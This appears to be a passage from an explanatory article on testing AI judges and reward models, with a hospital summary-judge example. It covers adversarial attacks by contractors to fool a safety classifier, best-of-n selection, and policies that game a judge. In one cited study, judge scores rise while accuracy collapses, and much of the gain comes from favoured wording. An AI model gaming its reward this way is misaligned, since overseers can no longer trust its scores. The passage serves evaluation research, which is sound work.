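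A random sample can also leave out a rare but important failure. The story generator redraws rejected sentences, so a bad sentence is more likely to get through after a prompt where the classifier rejects nearly everything else. Ziegler and colleagues gave such prompts up to 100 times the normal weight. By a rough calculation, one more miss at the highest weight would have raised the final system's estimated failure rate from 0.002% to between 0.04% and 0.05%. They warn that their confidence intervals are probably too narrow for this reason.

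If a judge misses none of the *n* faulty examples in a test, its false negative rate is probably below 3/*n*. At a rate of 3/*n*, it would get through *n* examples without a miss only about 5% of the time. To show that its judge misses fewer than 1% of faults, the hospital would need to test it on about 300 natural faults and find no misses. Doctors would have to read about 60,000 summaries to find that many faults.

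### Looking for failures on purpose

Timing how long people take to find a failure needs far less data than a random test. If people find failures at a steady rate, finding 33 against each judge gives an 80% chance of detecting an increase in the average time from 20 minutes to 40. That takes about 33 hours of work in total. Redwood detected a doubling in its attack times this way, when its random test showed no change.

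The result measures how much effort particular attackers need to fool a judge with particular methods, not how often the judge fails in ordinary use. Attackers also differ in skill and learn as they go, so Ziegler and colleagues randomly assigned each contractor a classifier for the day without revealing which one. They gave each classifier about the same attack time instead of collecting the same number of attacks, because contractors who were unusually good against one classifier could have biased the comparison. Evaluators should also rate how serious the failures are, because their contractors tended to submit borderline cases.

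Developers can then run each set of attacks against every judge, as Ziegler and colleagues did. Suppose attacks found on the hospital's old judge fool the new one 30% of the time, while attacks found on the new judge fool the old one 80% of the time. The new judge lacks many of the old one's faults but shares some. If both figures were 30%, the judges would have different weaknesses and neither would be clearly better. A developer who tested only the attacks found on the old judge would see 30% in both cases and might report a large improvement.

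Attack sets can also overstate failures by counting borderline cases as failures. Ziegler and colleagues' labellers could not answer "unsure" when judging the test attacks because of a misunderstanding with the labelling company, so many doubtful snippets counted as injuries. Labellers disagreed on 10.2% of the attacks, compared with 0.4% of ordinary snippets.

### Optimising against the judge

Another way to expose rare faults is to pick the answers that the judge likes best. In best-of-*n* selection, the policy writes *n* answers to the same question and the judge chooses the one with the highest score. If a fault appears in a share *q* of answers and the judge rates it above everything else, the chosen answer has the fault with probability

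$$1-(1-q)^n$$

If one answer in 1,000 has a fault, the chance that at least one answer in a sample has it is 1.6% for 16 answers and 63% for 1,000. A doctor who reads 100 random summaries has about a one in ten chance of seeing the fault at all, but would see it about 63 times if the judge chose each summary from 1,000 and always picked a faulty one when there was one.

The hospital should repeat the test with increasing values of *n* and have doctors rate the chosen summaries. Quality should rise with *n* if the judge is good. If it rises and then falls, the judge is overrating summaries with some rare fault. But the test can find only faults that the policy already produces, and a small *n* will miss most of the rare ones.

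Training a policy against the judge can make such faults common. In *Reward Under Attack*, the score from one judge of reasoning steps rose from about 0.1 to above 0.8 during training, while the policy's accuracy never exceeded 3% to 4%. With another judge, the score reached its maximum of 1.0 within 100 training steps and accuracy fell to zero.

The researchers then rephrased the trained policy's reasoning without changing its mathematical content. The average score, which had risen from 0.246 to 0.641 during training, fell to 0.472, so about 43% of the gain had come from wording the judge happened to favour. The rest of the gain survived rephrasing, but this doesn't show that the reasoning improved, because accuracy stayed low.

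A judge that works well for best-of-*n* selection can still fail when it is used to train a policy. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) compared several reward models on 500 questions, and three of them did about equally well in best-of-*n* selection. When the researchers used those three to train a policy with PPO, a common reinforcement learning method, two of them quickly led to worse answers. A developer who plans to train a policy should therefore test the judge by training a policy with it.

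Bukharin and colleagues say the only reliable measure of a reward model's robustness is how long it takes a policy to start exploiting it, but they acknowledge that human ratings are expensive and can miss small declines. The result also depends on the policy, the training method and the number of steps, so a policy that doesn't exploit the reward model in a short run may still do so in a longer one.

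Many researchers save money by using a gold reward model in place of human raters, but it can't reveal faults it shares with the model being tested. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* acknowledges a further gap between the gold labels and what people want, for example when labellers choose an answer that only appears to match their intent. The hospital should have doctors rate at least a sample of the final summaries.

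### Do test scores predict the quality of the trained policy?

Training a policy for every candidate judge takes a lot of compute, so developers would like to choose a judge by its test scores alone. Evidence from 2025 and 2026 suggests that this works fairly well for best-of-*n* selection and poorly for policy training. *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (2024) found only a weak positive link between accuracy and policy performance.

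*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) tested 113 reward models on 1,865 questions, most of which required choosing the one correct answer out of four. The models' scores correlated at 0.87 with the results of best-of-16 selection on seven other tests. The researchers then used 17 of the reward models to train an 8-billion-parameter policy. Low-scoring reward models tended to produce worse policies, but those scoring anywhere from 49.8 to 68.5 produced about equally good ones. Some top-scoring reward models did not improve the policy, usually because they had been built from a different line of models than the policy. Malik and colleagues advise developers to apply the recipe behind a high-scoring reward model to their own policy, instead of using the finished reward model.

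Even a correlation of 0.87 can allow a bad choice. Viola (2026), in *Ninety-Six Percent Correct*, proved that with *K* candidates, a correlation *r* guarantees nothing about the chosen one unless 1 − *r*² is below 2.92/*K*. With 113 candidates, *r* would have to be at least 0.987. At 0.87, there is no guarantee with more than about a dozen candidates. This is a worst case over all possible patterns of error, so it doesn't mean a bad choice is likely.

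Accuracy says even less about policy training because it ignores how far apart the scores are. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, proved that training is slow when a reward model gives similar scores to all the answers the policy is likely to write. Their lower bound on the training time grows as

$$\big(\text{average variance of the scores}\big)^{-1/3}$$

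so a thousandfold fall in variance raises the bound tenfold. Suppose the hospital's judge gives every summary by the current policy a score between 0.90 and 0.91 and gives invented hype 0.1. It could rank all of them correctly and still teach the policy very little. A different policy, whose summaries got more varied scores, might learn quickly from the same judge.

In *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a judge with 8 billion parameters was accurate on a fixed test but gave nearly identical scores to the answers within each of the eight groups examined. A judge with 1.7 billion parameters gave more varied scores and produced the better policy.

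Some mistakes by a reward model are harmless, and a few are useful. In *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026) simulated a policy that could give one excellent answer worth 1, one mediocre answer worth 0.8, or a bad answer worth −1. When the mediocre answer was much more common at the start, training with the correct rewards made the policy settle on it for a long time. Wrongly scoring the mediocre answer −1 made the policy learn the excellent answer without first settling on the mediocre one.

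They then trained four language models with each of 13 reward models, three times per combination. The correlation between a reward model's accuracy and the policy's improvement stayed below 0.4 and was negative in some settings. They also tried a version of accuracy that ignores a wrong ranking if the worse answers still score below the policy's average, since training tends to make those answers less likely anyway. This version usually predicted improvement better, but its correlation also stayed below 0.4.

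*Personalized RewardBench* (2026) reports that scores on its own benchmark have rank correlations of 0.26 with best-of-*n* results and 0.37 with PPO results, compared with 0.03 to 0.14 for two other benchmarks. Every coefficient is a multiple of 1/35, so they probably come from only six reward models, which would make them very imprecise.

A reward model can also reach the right verdict for a bad reason. In *R-Align*, Lai, Huang and colleagues (2026) compared two judges that explain their choices in words. The judges' accuracies differed by at most 0.6 points on three benchmarks, yet the policy trained with one kept improving while the policy trained with the other collapsed. On one benchmark, another model checked the explanations behind the judges' correct verdicts and found 59% unsound for the judge whose policy collapsed, against 40% for the other. In the paper's illustration, a user's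 presentation has gone badly, and a judge correctly prefers the sympathetic reply, but only because it uses bullet points. A policy trained on such verdicts could learn to add bullet points instead of sympathy.

Across the judges Lai and colleagues tested, accuracy had a correlation of only 0.22 to 0.38 with the quality of the trained policy. The correlation rose to between 0.92 and 0.96 when they counted a verdict only if its explanation was sound. The comparison included about seven judges with similar accuracies, so the low figures could easily be due to chance, and the one collapsed policy may account for much of the high ones. Still, asking a judge for its reasons adds little work to a test. The hospital could check whether its judge rejects the 5.4% summary because the figure contradicts the report or for an irrelevant reason.

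More training can make a judge more accurate but less useful for training policies. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) trained some judges of creative writing to reason before giving a verdict and others to give only a verdict. The reasoning judges were more accurate on a fixed test at every size, but the verdict-only judges produced the better policy in seven of eight matched comparisons. A reasoning judge saved partway through training, with 79.2% accuracy, produced a better policy than a later version of the same judge with 82.3%.

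The learned gold judge that decided which policies were better was itself a verdict-only judge from the same model family. When a different model compared 80 pairs of stories, it chose the story from the policy trained with a verdict-only judge 52.5% of the time, too close to 50% to confirm the advantage. The two kinds of judge had also been trained by different methods, so the experiment does not show that reasoning was the problem.

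A developer can use test scores to discard clearly poor reward models, then train the actual policy briefly with each remaining candidate and have people rate the resulting answers. If the differences are small, each candidate needs several runs. A hospital that uses its judge only as a filter can skip these training runs, because the judge's missed errors and false alarms on current summaries directly measure how well it filters.
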